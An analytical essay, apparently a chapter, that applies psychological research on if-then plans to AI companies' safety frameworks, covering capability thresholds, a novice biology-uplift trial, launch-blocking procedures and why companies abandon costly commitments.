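*If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) divides triggers into opportunities, such as a good time or a suitable event, and obstacles, which can come from outside or within the person. A trigger can also be a place, such as a vegetable stand on the way home, or a point during an activity, such as when a waiter takes your order.

Most of these triggers happen at a definite moment, and the planner can perceive them with little interpretation. A diner, for example, can see that the waiter has arrived. Clock times are easier to miss, but they need no interpretation once someone looks at a clock.

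Based on their experiments, Parks-Stamm and colleagues also advise choosing a cue that comes up often, because planning for one opportunity can make people overlook others. Someone who would buy most of her vegetables at the vegetable stand anyway loses little by concentrating on it. But if the stand accounts for only a tenth of her chances to buy vegetables, the plan could make her miss some of the others. They think this matters less when the cue is obvious, as a packet of cigarettes is to someone trying to quit.

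A trigger doesn't have to be very specific. Bieleke and colleagues describe a study of 133 British office workers by Epton and Armitage. Some planned for particular obstacles to exercise, such as the gym being closed, while others used a single general trigger, "If I'm tempted not to be physically active". Two months later both groups reported more exercise, while the control group reported less, and the kind of trigger made no difference. This result may not carry over to companies with vaguely worded thresholds, because people can feel temptation directly, however vaguely they have described it.

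A capability threshold lacks all three features. Nobody can perceive that a model is able to guide a novice through making a weapon. There is also no obvious moment when the ability arrives, since it may improve a little with each model, or when users find better ways to prompt an existing one. Judging whether a model has the ability takes a great deal of interpretation. If cue accessibility works for a company's evaluators as it does for students, they may be quick to spot a conversation about anthrax among test transcripts, but they still wouldn't know from this whether the model could guide a novice through the whole process.

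The drawback of planning may carry over to companies better than the benefit does. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) notes that, as far as he knows, all the major efforts to define thresholds or test for dangerous abilities focus on roughly the same four areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI systems acting autonomously. An evaluation team with limited staff will naturally look hardest for what is on its list. A danger outside these areas could be overlooked, like the other five-letter words in the story. The analogy is limited because the students were short of attention for a few seconds, whereas a company can hire more people, but the new hires would still have to know what to look for.

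### From a test result to a crossed threshold

In 2024, one of OpenAI's thresholds referred to "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Its example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI has revised its framework since then, but any threshold that depends on how much a model helps a novice requires a similar series of judgements:

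1. Staff decide what the threshold means. "Improved" could mean better than a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. They also have to settle how many novices would need to succeed and how dangerous a "threat" has to be.
2. They choose the tests, which have to use something easier or safer than a real weapon, such as growing a harmless virus or answering questions about biology. Someone has to judge which steps really hold novices back. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests having a human expert play the part of a future AI model and advise novices over Slack, to see where they need the most help.
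3. They try to get the best performance they can out of the model. A model that fails with one set of prompts may succeed with other prompts, further training or extra tools, so they have to judge when they have tried hard enough.
4. They interpret the scores. A high score may mean that the model has memorized similar questions from its training data. Staff have to allow for this and decide what score is high enough to worry about.
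5. They put the results together. A model may do well on written questions and badly on laboratory tasks, and somebody has to decide which of these counts for more.
6. Someone with the authority to do so declares that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold. This can be an expensive thing to say, and a later section looks at the pressure not to say it.

The jogger, by comparison, has to look at a clock.

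These steps are easier than they sound for a weak model, because it fails even the easy tests. Once models pass those tests, vague wording leaves a lot of room for argument about what a harder test should be.

Karnofsky proposes that companies define "limit evals", the hardest tests that they could in principle run within a year or so and use for important decisions. One example is a test of whether a model can walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be unable to cause a catastrophe in the real world, but the company would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model could cause one, and act accordingly.

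### The grey zone

Karnofsky says a company is in the "grey zone" when it can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risks on others, but with evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. He expects companies to spend a long time in the grey zone.

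Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and made this argument to defend loosening the company's framework, so he had a reason to stress how unclear the evidence is. But an independent trial shows the same problem.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came about as close to the ideal experiment as anyone has publicly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

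The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. AI didn't appear to help, as four of the 77 people with it completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

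But so few people succeeded in either group that we can learn very little from the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

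Other results favour AI somewhat. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for all but one step, more people completed it in the AI group than in the other group. Using combined data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They ran this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

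It is hard to say what a company should conclude. By a standard calculation, 4 successes out of 77 are compatible with a true completion rate between about 2% and 13%, a range that includes Karnofsky's 10% mark for a "substantial" chance. The tasks were also easier than the real work in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one continuous process. But a determined person might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI, and a better model. Two in five of the participants with AI never uploaded a photo of their work to it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

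Results on written tests, meanwhile, suggest danger. Before the trial began, leading models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask and may not recognize wrong answers, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

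So an evaluator could reasonably conclude from the benchmarks that the threshold had been crossed, or from the trial's main result that it hadn't. More participants would narrow the range, but this trial already took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published it almost six months after the last session, when companies had already released newer models.

### Making the trigger easier to see

A company can tie its safeguards to a trigger that is easier to recognize, rather than wait for the ability itself.

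A company can set the trigger earlier, as with the buffer in Karnofsky's primer. This gives it time to prepare and makes testing mistakes less dangerous. But the company will sometimes restrict or delay a model that would have been harmless. It also has to guess how wide the buffer should be, and the trial suggests that such guesses can be far off. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. An early trigger may also be easier to argue away, because everyone knows that crossing it isn't dangerous in itself.

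A score on a particular test would be much more like a psychologist's cue. With a trigger such as "if the model outscores the average expert on this virology test," the score appears at a definite moment, and two people reading it will agree on whether it is above the mark. But a score can be only loosely connected to the danger, as the gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory results shows. Memorization can raise a score, and poor prompting can lower it, without changing how dangerous the model is. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could also switch to a less demanding test when it next revised its framework.

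Testing on a fixed schedule deals best with the problem of noticing. If a company tests every model when it finishes training and again every three months, nobody has to spot anything, because the end of training or the date is the cue. People handle both kinds of trigger well, and a company can put them in a project plan that many people will see. But a schedule doesn't determine what result would count, and a model could become more dangerous between two tests if someone found a better way of prompting it or gave it new tools. A trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues also wouldn't fit between the end of training and a typical launch.

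The remaining option is to act when the company can't rule out that a model has the ability. The grey zone then becomes part of the trigger, so uncertainty leads to more safeguards rather than more debate. Anthropic took this approach when it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, as a later section explains. This option is the most cautious of the four and potentially the most expensive, because there may always be something that tests of a capable model can't rule out. Declaring that the trigger has been met is also less likely to alarm governments or competitors, since the company is only admitting that it doesn't know whether the model has the ability.

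A trigger worded as "cannot rule out" is usable only if it includes a number. The trial's combined estimate would more or less exclude the possibility that mid-2025 models made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it wouldn't exclude a doubling. Whether those models met the trigger therefore depends on how large an increase the company had set as its threshold.

These options work better together. A company could test every model four weeks before release, treat a score above a set threshold as a warning, and then require the safeguards unless harder tests ruled out, say, a doubling of a novice's chances. Its staff would still have to judge whether the harder tests were good enough, but they would have chosen the date, the threshold and the size of the increase before they knew which launch would be affected.

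## Acting on the plan without deciding again

If-then plans also seem to work by linking the trigger to a response, so that people start acting sooner and with less thought. The evidence that planners start sooner is fairly good, but the evidence that starting takes them little effort comes from a few small studies. Planners can still change their minds, and in one experiment most of them dropped the planned response once it cost them money. A company has to build most of its response before the trigger occurs, and when it does occur, managers will probably meet to decide what to do.

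### Starting sooner

Without a plan, a person who notices a good opportunity still has to decide whether to take it. A plan is supposed to remove that step. Parks-Stamm and colleagues write that the planned response starts "without a second act of conscious will". Psychologists compare this to a habit, except that planning once, rather than repetition, links the situation to the action. They call an action automatic if it starts quickly, takes little mental effort and needs no conscious decision at the time.

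Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997) reported three early studies in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*. In one, they asked 111 female students in Munich to name an easy project and a difficult one that they meant to finish over the Christmas break, and to say whether they had already decided when and where to start each one. The students finished 62% of the difficult projects that had a plan and 22% of those that didn't. For easy projects, the figures were 84% and 78%, a difference that could well be due to chance.

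These students had decided for themselves whether to plan, and they planned more often for projects that were important to them or closer to completion. Planning was still clearly associated with finishing when the researchers adjusted for each of these differences separately. But something they hadn't measured could explain the association, so they also ran an experiment.

The researchers asked 86 students to write a report within two days on how they had spent Christmas Eve. Half of the students chose a time and place for writing. In the published result, 71% of these planners wrote on time, compared with 32% of the others. These are percentages of the 36 reports that the researchers could match to a group (12 of 17 and 6 of 19), and most students never sent a report. If the groups were equal in size and we count everyone else as having failed, about 28% of the planners wrote on time, compared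 with 14% of the others. The planners' rate is still twice as high, but with so few people the difference is no longer statistically significant.

Planning didn't significantly change how many students sent a report. It mainly changed when they wrote it. Planners wrote theirs an average of 2.3 days after Christmas Eve, compared with 7.7 days for the others. Ten of the 12 planners who met the deadline wrote on the day they had chosen. This suggests that the plan helped them start at a particular moment rather than making them keener on the task.

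The last study measured that moment more precisely. Sixty male students watched a video of a man making hostile remarks about foreigners and marked the points where it would be good to interrupt. Some also told themselves "I will speak up here!" at each mark. When the students could later stop the video and argue back, those who had told themselves this spoke up an average of 4.8 seconds away from their marks, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant.

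Students who had planned when to speak up argued more convincingly than the others if they were interested in the topic (2.8 against 2.3 on a four-point scale), but less convincingly if they weren't (2.4 against 2.7). Gollwitzer and Brandstatter concluded that a plan helps people who have a good response available, but can commit other people to a bad one.

### How much effort it takes

If a response is automatic, people should manage it even when they are busy with something else. Brandstatter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) tested this with 68 male students in *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*. The students had to press a button whenever a number appeared on a screen while they worked on a list of nonsense syllables. Half resolved to respond particularly fast to the number 5, and the other half prepared by writing that number down 25 times.

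The planners responded to the number 5 about 34 milliseconds faster than to other numbers, while the students who had copied it out responded to it 5 milliseconds faster. The plan gave a similar advantage whether the students were memorizing the syllables or only saying what came to mind. In another experiment, 33 students used a mouse to follow a circle around the screen while they responded to numbers. They responded to the chosen number 83 milliseconds faster than to the others when they had a plan, and 62 milliseconds faster when they had only copied the number out. Again, making the circle task harder didn't significantly reduce the plan's advantage.

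But an experiment with 33 people could easily miss a moderate reduction. The students also responded to the planned number more slowly when following the circle became harder, so acting on the plan took some effort. These experiments do suggest that a plan still helps people who are distracted.

Brandstatter and colleagues found a much larger effect in a hospital. At ten in the morning, an experimenter asked 41 patients being treated for opiate addiction to write a curriculum vitae by five that afternoon. About half planned when, where and how they would start. The rest made the same kind of plan for their lunch. Twelve of the 20 patients who planned the task handed in a curriculum vitae, and none of the 21 others did. Even among patients who still had withdrawal symptoms, eight out of ten with a plan for the task succeeded. Both groups had felt about equally obliged to do the task, so a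 difference in goal strength is unlikely to explain the result. But this was one small study, and a larger one might find a much smaller difference.

Plans also sped up responses in 20 patients with schizophrenia, and Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) found the same in people with brain lesions. The 33 students who followed the circle were part of the same project as the patients with lesions, so the papers on these two groups are not independent evidence.

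Other measures of effort give mixed results. Bieleke and colleagues describe an experiment that estimated effort from people's heart activity. On a difficult task, planners did as well as the others with less effort, but on a very difficult one they put in more effort. Each group had 8 to 15 people. In another study, 62 women tried to hold two interlocked rings for as long as possible without letting them touch. Those who had planned to ignore the strain lasted no longer than the others and felt exhausted sooner.

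The claim that people start faster with a plan is the best supported of these, because the effect appears in several tasks and in both students and patients. The evidence on effort is thinner and less consistent. Only a few studies have tested whether people can act on a plan without a conscious decision. In some of them, plans had an effect even though the trigger appeared too briefly for people to notice it. Most of this work comes from Gollwitzer and his collaborators.

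It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from noticing the trigger and how much from its link to the response. The "avenda" experiment in the previous section suggested that both contribute, and *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) cites a later analysis that reached the same conclusion. Both results rely on mediation analysis, which can't rule out other explanations. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) partly avoids this problem with a poker experiment. Two groups planned for the same trigger, an unfavourable situation, but one planned to think carefully and the other to decide quickly. The groups then played differently, and since the trigger was the same, noticing it more easily can't explain the difference.

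### Two meanings of precommitment

The "then" part of a plan is a precommitted response in the sense that the person has already chosen it, but she remains free to do something else. A jogger who plans to go out at seven can still turn over and go back to sleep. To rule that out, or at least attach a penalty to it, she would need a commitment device as well as the plan.

In three experiments by Legrand and colleagues, which Bieleke and colleagues summarize, 240 students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. One of the correct cards always appeared before the others, so picking it was fastest. But the students discovered that picking this card had an unpleasant consequence, which differed between experiments. The table shows how often they chose this card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

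| Consequence of choosing the early card | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing white noise | 74%, then 60% | 72%, then 70% |
| Having to press a key repeatedly | 73%, then 63% | 74%, then 77% |
| Losing money | 60%, then 39% | 72%, then 31% |

Planners kept going when the consequence was a minor annoyance, but when it was a loss of money, they gave up the early card at least as readily as the students who only had the goal. Bieleke and colleagues see this as a strength of if-then plans, because people can abandon a goal that isn't worth what they lose by pursuing it. It would be a weakness in an AI company's safety commitment, because postponing a launch is much more like losing money than like hearing a burst of noise.

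### What a company can do when the trigger arrives

In nearly all of these experiments, the planned response was a small act that one person could do at once. Even the patients only had to write a curriculum vitae. Doerflinger and colleagues point out that a plan automates only the start of a response, and the rest may still take thought and effort. That is fine for someone who has until five o'clock to finish, but a company's safeguards have to exist before the trigger occurs. Anthropic, for example, was working on classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers, well before it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025.

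If plans help people get started, a company needs them most at the beginning of that work. A suitable plan might be "if we approve a new training run, then the head of security will book the secure servers that week". Everyone involved can see the trigger, and the head of security can respond at once. A company could make several plans like this, which would resemble the psychologists' plans more closely than its published commitment does.

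When a model reaches the capability threshold, the main question is whether the safeguards are good enough. The usual wording of the "then" part leaves this question to officers and boards. Karnofsky's "must be in place" doesn't specify who must put the mitigations in place, or who judges whether the developer needs more time. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards past its "High" threshold, but someone still has to decide what is sufficient. This wording isn't unreasonable, but people will make these judgements just before a launch, when the company has the most to lose by waiting.

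A company could settle more of them in advance. Here is a typical clause, followed by two more specific versions. The job titles and numbers are only illustrations.

1. "If a model passes the threshold, sufficient safeguards must be in place before we deploy it."
2. "If a model passes the threshold, the head of security will move its weights to the secure servers, and the head of safeguards will install filters against requests for help with weapons. We will not deploy the model until both have finished."
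3. "If a model outscores the average expert on our virology test, the release manager will cancel its launch date the same day. The head of security will move its weights to the secure servers within a week. An outside team will then have 200 hours to get a usable answer to any of 20 agreed questions about weapons. The release manager will set a new date only if the team fails. The board can overrule this by a written vote, which we will publish within seven days."

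The middle version specifies who will do what, but it gives no deadline and no way to tell whether the filters work. The last version gives both, and its first step is a delay that one person can order in a few minutes.

The last version still requires plenty of judgement. Someone has to choose the questions, and a weak outside team would make poor safeguards look strong. But the company makes most of these choices in advance, and if the board changes its mind, it has to do so openly.

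The last version deliberately leaves out which filters to use. The students who knew little about their topic argued worse when they had planned to speak up. Similarly, a company that names a particular safeguard years ahead may commit itself to one that turns out not to work. It is safer to specify the person, the deadline and the test, and let the engineers choose the method.

### Substitutes for automatic action

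A company can also arrange for some steps to happen without anyone deciding again. The simplest way is probably to use software that blocks a model's release unless the required test results and signatures are on record. If the people in charge are busy, away or still arguing, the model stays unreleased.

The software block does much of what a plan is meant to do for the jogger, because the chosen course goes ahead without another debate. It also provides a little of the stronger kind of precommitment, because getting around it takes a deliberate act that leaves a trace. But whoever runs the company can usually order someone to change the software, so the block can be no stronger than the rules about who may do that.

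A company could also make a named officer responsible for stopping the launch. Otherwise, everyone who sees the test result may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The psychology might also apply directly, because the officer is a person and can make her own if-then plan: "If the score is above the limit, then I will cancel the launch date before I talk to anyone about it". She can do this at once, and the trigger is a number on a page. Judging by the card experiments, such a plan might well help her through an awkward phone call. It would be less likely to help if she thought she could lose her job for cancelling the launch.

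A company can also rehearse, for example by pretending twice a year that a model has crossed a threshold and having staff go through the whole procedure. Habits form through repetition, so a rehearsed procedure is closer to a habit than to an if-then plan. Rehearsing would also reveal practical problems, such as nobody on duty at the weekend being able to get into the release system. It can't reveal whether people would follow the procedure when a real launch was at stake, because the company loses nothing by cancelling a pretend one.

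### Planning to think

One objection is that people shouldn't respond automatically to a test result that may be ambiguous. A mistaken alarm could delay a harmless and useful model, and a hurried response could leave out an important safeguard. On this view, if-then plans would reduce deliberation just when the company needs more of it.

But the planned response can itself be to deliberate. In an experiment by Henderson and colleagues, described by Doerflinger and colleagues, people answered knowledge questions using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to respond to disappointing feedback by switching strategies, and others by thinking about how their strategy was going. After bad overall feedback, those who had planned to switch did so whether or not their recent results were improving. Those who had planned to think took more of the evidence into account, switching only if their recent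 results were also getting worse.

Doerflinger and colleagues tested whether a more general plan, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!", would help people abandon a failing course of action. People tend to persist because they don't want to admit a mistake or write off what they have already spent. In the first experiment, 83 people played a finance chief who invested €10 million in one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another €8 million between the two.

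The planners put somewhat less of the new money into the division they had originally chosen. If they were thinking more carefully about the results, this reduction should have depended on whether the division had done badly, but there was no good evidence that it did. Doerflinger and colleagues say that the plan may simply have made people more willing to change course.

The poker experiments are more convincing because the players could win real money and the researchers could calculate the odds. Players paid to reveal cards one at a time, and each card cost twice as much as the one before. They could stop at any point but lost what they had already paid. Among 63 students, those who had planned to deliberate adjusted their decisions more closely to the odds than those who had planned to decide quickly. They also took longer to decide, especially when they were likely to lose.

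The last experiment had 102 participants and added a group with no plan. This time the trigger was any new card. According to the published statistical model, a typical player with a 90% chance of losing would pay for another card about 65% of the time after planning to deliberate, about 73% after planning to decide quickly, and about 74% with no plan. Planning to deliberate was a useful improvement, but those players still made a lot of bad bets. The difference between the two planning groups in how closely they followed the odds was also barely significant (p = 0.048).

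Players who had planned to deliberate took an average of 3.37 seconds per decision, only slightly longer than the 3.15 seconds for players with no plan. None of these experiments included a group that was just told to think carefully, so they don't show that the if-then form made the difference. But they do show that people can plan to deliberate, so a planned response doesn't have to be thoughtless.

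Deliberation might not make a company more cautious. Bieleke and colleagues describe a bargaining game in which one player proposed how to divide 20 points, worth real money, and the other could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Second players who had planned to think carefully took longer than those who had planned to trust their intuition, and were more likely to accept unfair offers. Accepting was sensible in that game, since a small payment is better than none. But a board that thinks carefully about an expensive delay may also find good financial reasons not to delay.

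A company could therefore plan to stop the launch first and deliberate afterwards. Otherwise, the model will come out on the launch date unless the board agrees to stop it. If the release manager has already cancelled the date, the board can take as long as it likes, and the model stays unreleased until someone makes a case for releasing it.

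## Whether the planner still wants the goal

If-then plans help people more when they strongly want the goal, and may do nothing for people who hardly want it. The plans can make people less likely to forget, miss opportunities, get distracted or give in to temptation. But they don't seem to stop people from dropping a goal that has become too burdensome. This is a serious problem for the comparison with AI companies, because a company that abandons a safety measure may have remembered it and decided that it was too expensive.

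### Strong goals and weak goals

If a plan works like a habit, it might keep working when the person doesn't currently want to act. Heckhausen and Beckmann described a man who decided to buy a magazine at the end of the day and thought through which shelves he would search. When he next crossed the street near the newsstand, he found himself in front of it, although he had meant to come later. *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) cites this case as a reason to suspect that plans take effect whatever the state of the goal, and reports two experiments that tested this.

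In one study, 85 British students said how many hours of independent study they intended to do on each day of the next week. Some of them, chosen at random, also wrote down where and when they would study. A week later, everyone reported how much they had studied. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much a plan added for students with weak, average and strong goals.

| Goal strength | Intended study per day | Extra study per day with a plan |
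|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.4 hours | 0.3 hours (not statistically significant) |
| Average | 2.8 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Strong | 4.2 hours | 1.4 hours |

In all three rows, the plan added between a quarter and a third of the time the students had intended to study. A student who means to study for only an hour and a half has less to gain from a plan, at least in hours. This is a simpler way to read the figures than as clear support for the idea that plans need a strong goal.

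Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer acknowledge that how many hours someone intends to study isn't the same as how much they want to study. They therefore reanalysed an earlier study of workplace health and safety courses, which had used a standard measure of intention and recorded attendance objectively. Planning made no difference to people who had little intention of going. It clearly helped those with a strong intention, and the result for those in between just missed statistical significance. This is better evidence, although people who strongly intend to go on a safety course probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

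The other experiment tested whether the goal also has to be active, meaning that something in the situation has brought it to mind, even if the person isn't aware of it. Students solved puzzles from an intelligence test and knew that accuracy mattered most. Half planned to press the answer key as soon as they thought they had the answer, and the rest made an unrelated plan. Before the main task, they all did a word search, which for some students contained words like "rapid" and "sprint" that the researchers hoped would activate the goal of being quick.

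| Average time per puzzle | Unrelated plan | Plan to answer quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 6.1 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Words about speed | 6.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The plan saved 2.6 seconds per puzzle after the words about speed and 0.7 seconds after the neutral words. The smaller difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 40 students in the analysis, it could still be real. Psychologists have also had trouble repeating many experiments that use hidden words to activate goals, so I wouldn't put much weight on this one.

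Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects across their 642 tests when people were highly motivated to pursue the goal. An earlier study of healthy eating found no sign that the effect of plans depended on goal strength, but almost everyone in it strongly intended to eat well, so it had little chance of detecting a difference. It is fairly safe to say that plans work better when people want the goal, but less certain that they work only then.

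Making a plan doesn't supply the missing motivation, as the 66 tests described earlier suggested. After the study week, the students with plans didn't intend to study more the following week than the others did. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer advise checking that people want the goal before using if-then plans, and working on their motivation if they don't.

### Five kinds of failure

Whether a plan can help depends on why the person would otherwise fail. The table lists five kinds of failure, with an invented example of each for the jogger and for an AI company.

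| Kind of failure | The jogger | An AI company | Do plans reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | She doesn't think of jogging until bedtime | Nobody remembers that an updated model needs new tests | Yes |
| Missing the moment | She remembers after she has left for work | Staff contact outside testers too late for them to finish | Yes |
| Distraction | She starts answering emails | Engineers leave the safeguards to deal with an outage | Yes, in some experiments |
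| Passing temptation | She stays in her warm bed and regrets it by nine | Managers skip a test to launch on Friday and regret it on Monday | Yes, in some experiments |
| Change of mind about the cost | She decides that she needs the hour for a second job | Executives decide that they can't afford a delay while rivals go ahead | Probably not |

Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young people forgot to do something they had intended to do just five seconds earlier. When they had to divide their attention, 24% forgot. Sheeran and Webb add that people are especially likely to miss an opportunity if it is brief or rare, or if they haven't decided between several ways of reaching the goal.

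*Weakness of the will* (Gollwitzer, 2014) lists studies in which plans reduced each of the first four kinds of failure. Plans helped people remember to take vitamins, epilepsy drugs and contraceptive pills. They also helped people start things they were reluctant to do, such as having a mammogram or becoming active again after joint surgery. Students with plans were better at ignoring distracting videos, and dieters with plans were better at resisting snacks. However, Gollwitzer is reviewing research on his own idea and mostly cites successes. The average effects in the earlier section on follow-through suggest that plans often reduce these failures only slightly.

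*Nothing Will Stop Me?* (Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on changes of mind. It reports the card experiments from the previous section, in which planners put up with noise and extra effort but gave up the fastest card when it cost them money. Each player in the money experiment started with 1,000 points, and more points at the end meant a better chance of winning one of five €100 prizes. The fastest card cost 5 points and the slower correct card cost 1. Over the 192 rounds, always choosing the fastest card would have cost 960 points and always choosing the slower one would have cost 192, so giving up the fastest card was a sensible decision.

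The planners also came to care less about responding quickly. After the task, they rated the strength of this goal at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.5 among players who had the goal but no plan. In another version, players lost 3 points whichever card they chose. The planners then kept choosing the fastest card to the end, and the two groups rated the goal almost equally. So the planners were put off because the fastest card lost them more points than the other card, not simply because it lost them points. But the players rated the goal only before and after the task, so we can't tell whether caring less was a cause or a result of the planners giving up.

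Legrand and colleagues think a plan reduces the effort a response takes, so people keep going as long as the goal seems worth the remaining effort. On this account, a plan can help someone overcome a small obstacle but not a large one.

It can be hard to tell a passing temptation from a change of mind, because people who give in often find reasons why it was all right. One test is whether they would still defend the decision once the temptation had gone. The jogger who took a second job probably would, unlike the one who stayed in bed. This test is harder to apply to a company. Executives who want to launch on Friday will usually have a document justifying the launch, and once they have defended it in public, they have a strong reason to keep defending it after the temptation has gone.

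Going over the reasons for a plan again may weaken it. Gollwitzer cites research in which adding a "why" to if-then plans made them less effective. He suggests that thinking about reasons returns people to the deliberate way of acting that a plan is meant to replace. A company can hardly avoid going over its reasons, since it has to explain an expensive delay to its staff and investors.

### When the price is too high

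Suppose a company has promised to postpone any launch until its safeguards are ready. The safeguards are a month behind, and a rival is about to release a similar model. The executives have seen the test results and remember the promise, but they decide to launch anyway. They had already noticed the trigger, so a plan that made it easier to notice wouldn't have helped. A quicker response wouldn't have helped much either, because they would have reversed it.

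This is the most serious objection to the analogy. When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, as a later section describes, its main reason was that rivals wouldn't pause too. Williams and Freund (2026) explain this as a collective action problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the company's safety framework. The risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slows down alone bears the whole disadvantage and may not make the world much safer. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave less responsible developers in the lead.

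A company that reasons like this can say that it wants safety as much as ever and has only changed its mind about how to achieve it. Likewise, if the jogger's doctor tells her to rest her knee, she can drop her plan to jog and still want to be healthy. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company sincerely believes that a delay would make the world less safe or has found a respectable reason to do what it wanted anyway. Perhaps its executives can't always tell either. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

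A burdensome response can also make people less willing to recognize the trigger. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said that its old framework gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because this would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Individuals do something similar when they avoid checking their bank balance or tracking what they eat. Sheeran and Webb call this "The Ostrich Problem" and trace it to people's desire to think well of themselves. Although if-then plans make people quicker to notice their triggers in the laboratory, a burdensome enough response could make a company slower to notice its own.

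### Neglect and daily priorities

One reply is that companies also break promises through neglect, and we are less likely to hear about it. A company that withdraws a commitment usually has to announce it, and people then argue about it for weeks, but there is no announcement when nobody books the outside testers. Judging from the best-known cases, we therefore probably overestimate how often companies drop safety measures because of their cost, though it is hard to say by how much.

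A large company can easily neglect things. Its research and product teams may each think the other is arranging a test. Many safeguards also take months to prepare, and Sheeran and Webb note that even people with strong intentions often fail to prepare. Someone can firmly intend to use a condom and still not have one when they need it. In the study of safety courses, planning helped people who already strongly intended to attend, so something other than a lack of motivation must have been keeping some of them away. They were attending as individuals, but the example does at least come from the workplace.

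Another reply is that nearly everyone in a company may want a safety measure and still put it off every day. They call back a customer or fix a bug first, and by the end of the quarter the work hasn't started. No one decided to give it up, just as Bob didn't decide against having his mole examined. This looks like a lack of interest from outside, but if people want the goal strongly and only put it off for more immediate tasks, a plan could help. The puzzle experiment also suggests, weakly, that it matters whether people have the goal in mind when they act. A company could begin each launch meeting with the safety results, before anybody mentions the launch date.

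Sheeran and Webb report that the best indicator that a person will carry out an intention is whether it stays the same over time, which predicts action better than how certain the person feels. By analogy, comparing a company's safety framework with last year's version may be a better way to judge the strength of its goal than asking its executives how seriously they take it.

These replies convince me that a company has good reasons to make if-then plans for booking tests, preparing safeguards and handing work from one team to another. But they don't answer the objection where it matters most. The pressure to launch is likely to be strongest for the most capable models, because they are worth the most money, and these are also the models most likely to be dangerous.

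### What publicity adds

A company's commitment is public, so breaking it can be embarrassing. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted a lot of public scrutiny and possibly action by regulators. A public commitment therefore gives a company a new reason to keep its word, while an if-then plan alone doesn't give the planner a new reason to follow it.

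The experiments don't rely on embarrassment. The students who planned their study hours filled in their questionnaires under anonymous codes so that they would worry less about how they looked. We therefore can't infer from the evidence for if-then plans how strongly publicity affects a company.

Research on individuals suggests that outside pressure is a weaker motive than wanting the result. According to Sheeran and Webb, people's own beliefs about the outcome of acting are a better basis for an intention than social pressure. *Self-regulatory Problems* describes research by Koestner and colleagues in which plans helped more with personal projects that matched people's interests and values. (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer point out that Koestner and colleagues tested a slightly different question, which was whether a good match predicted progress better among people with plans.) But a company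 may be more sensitive to pressure than a person is, because it can lose customers, employees and investors if it breaks a promise.

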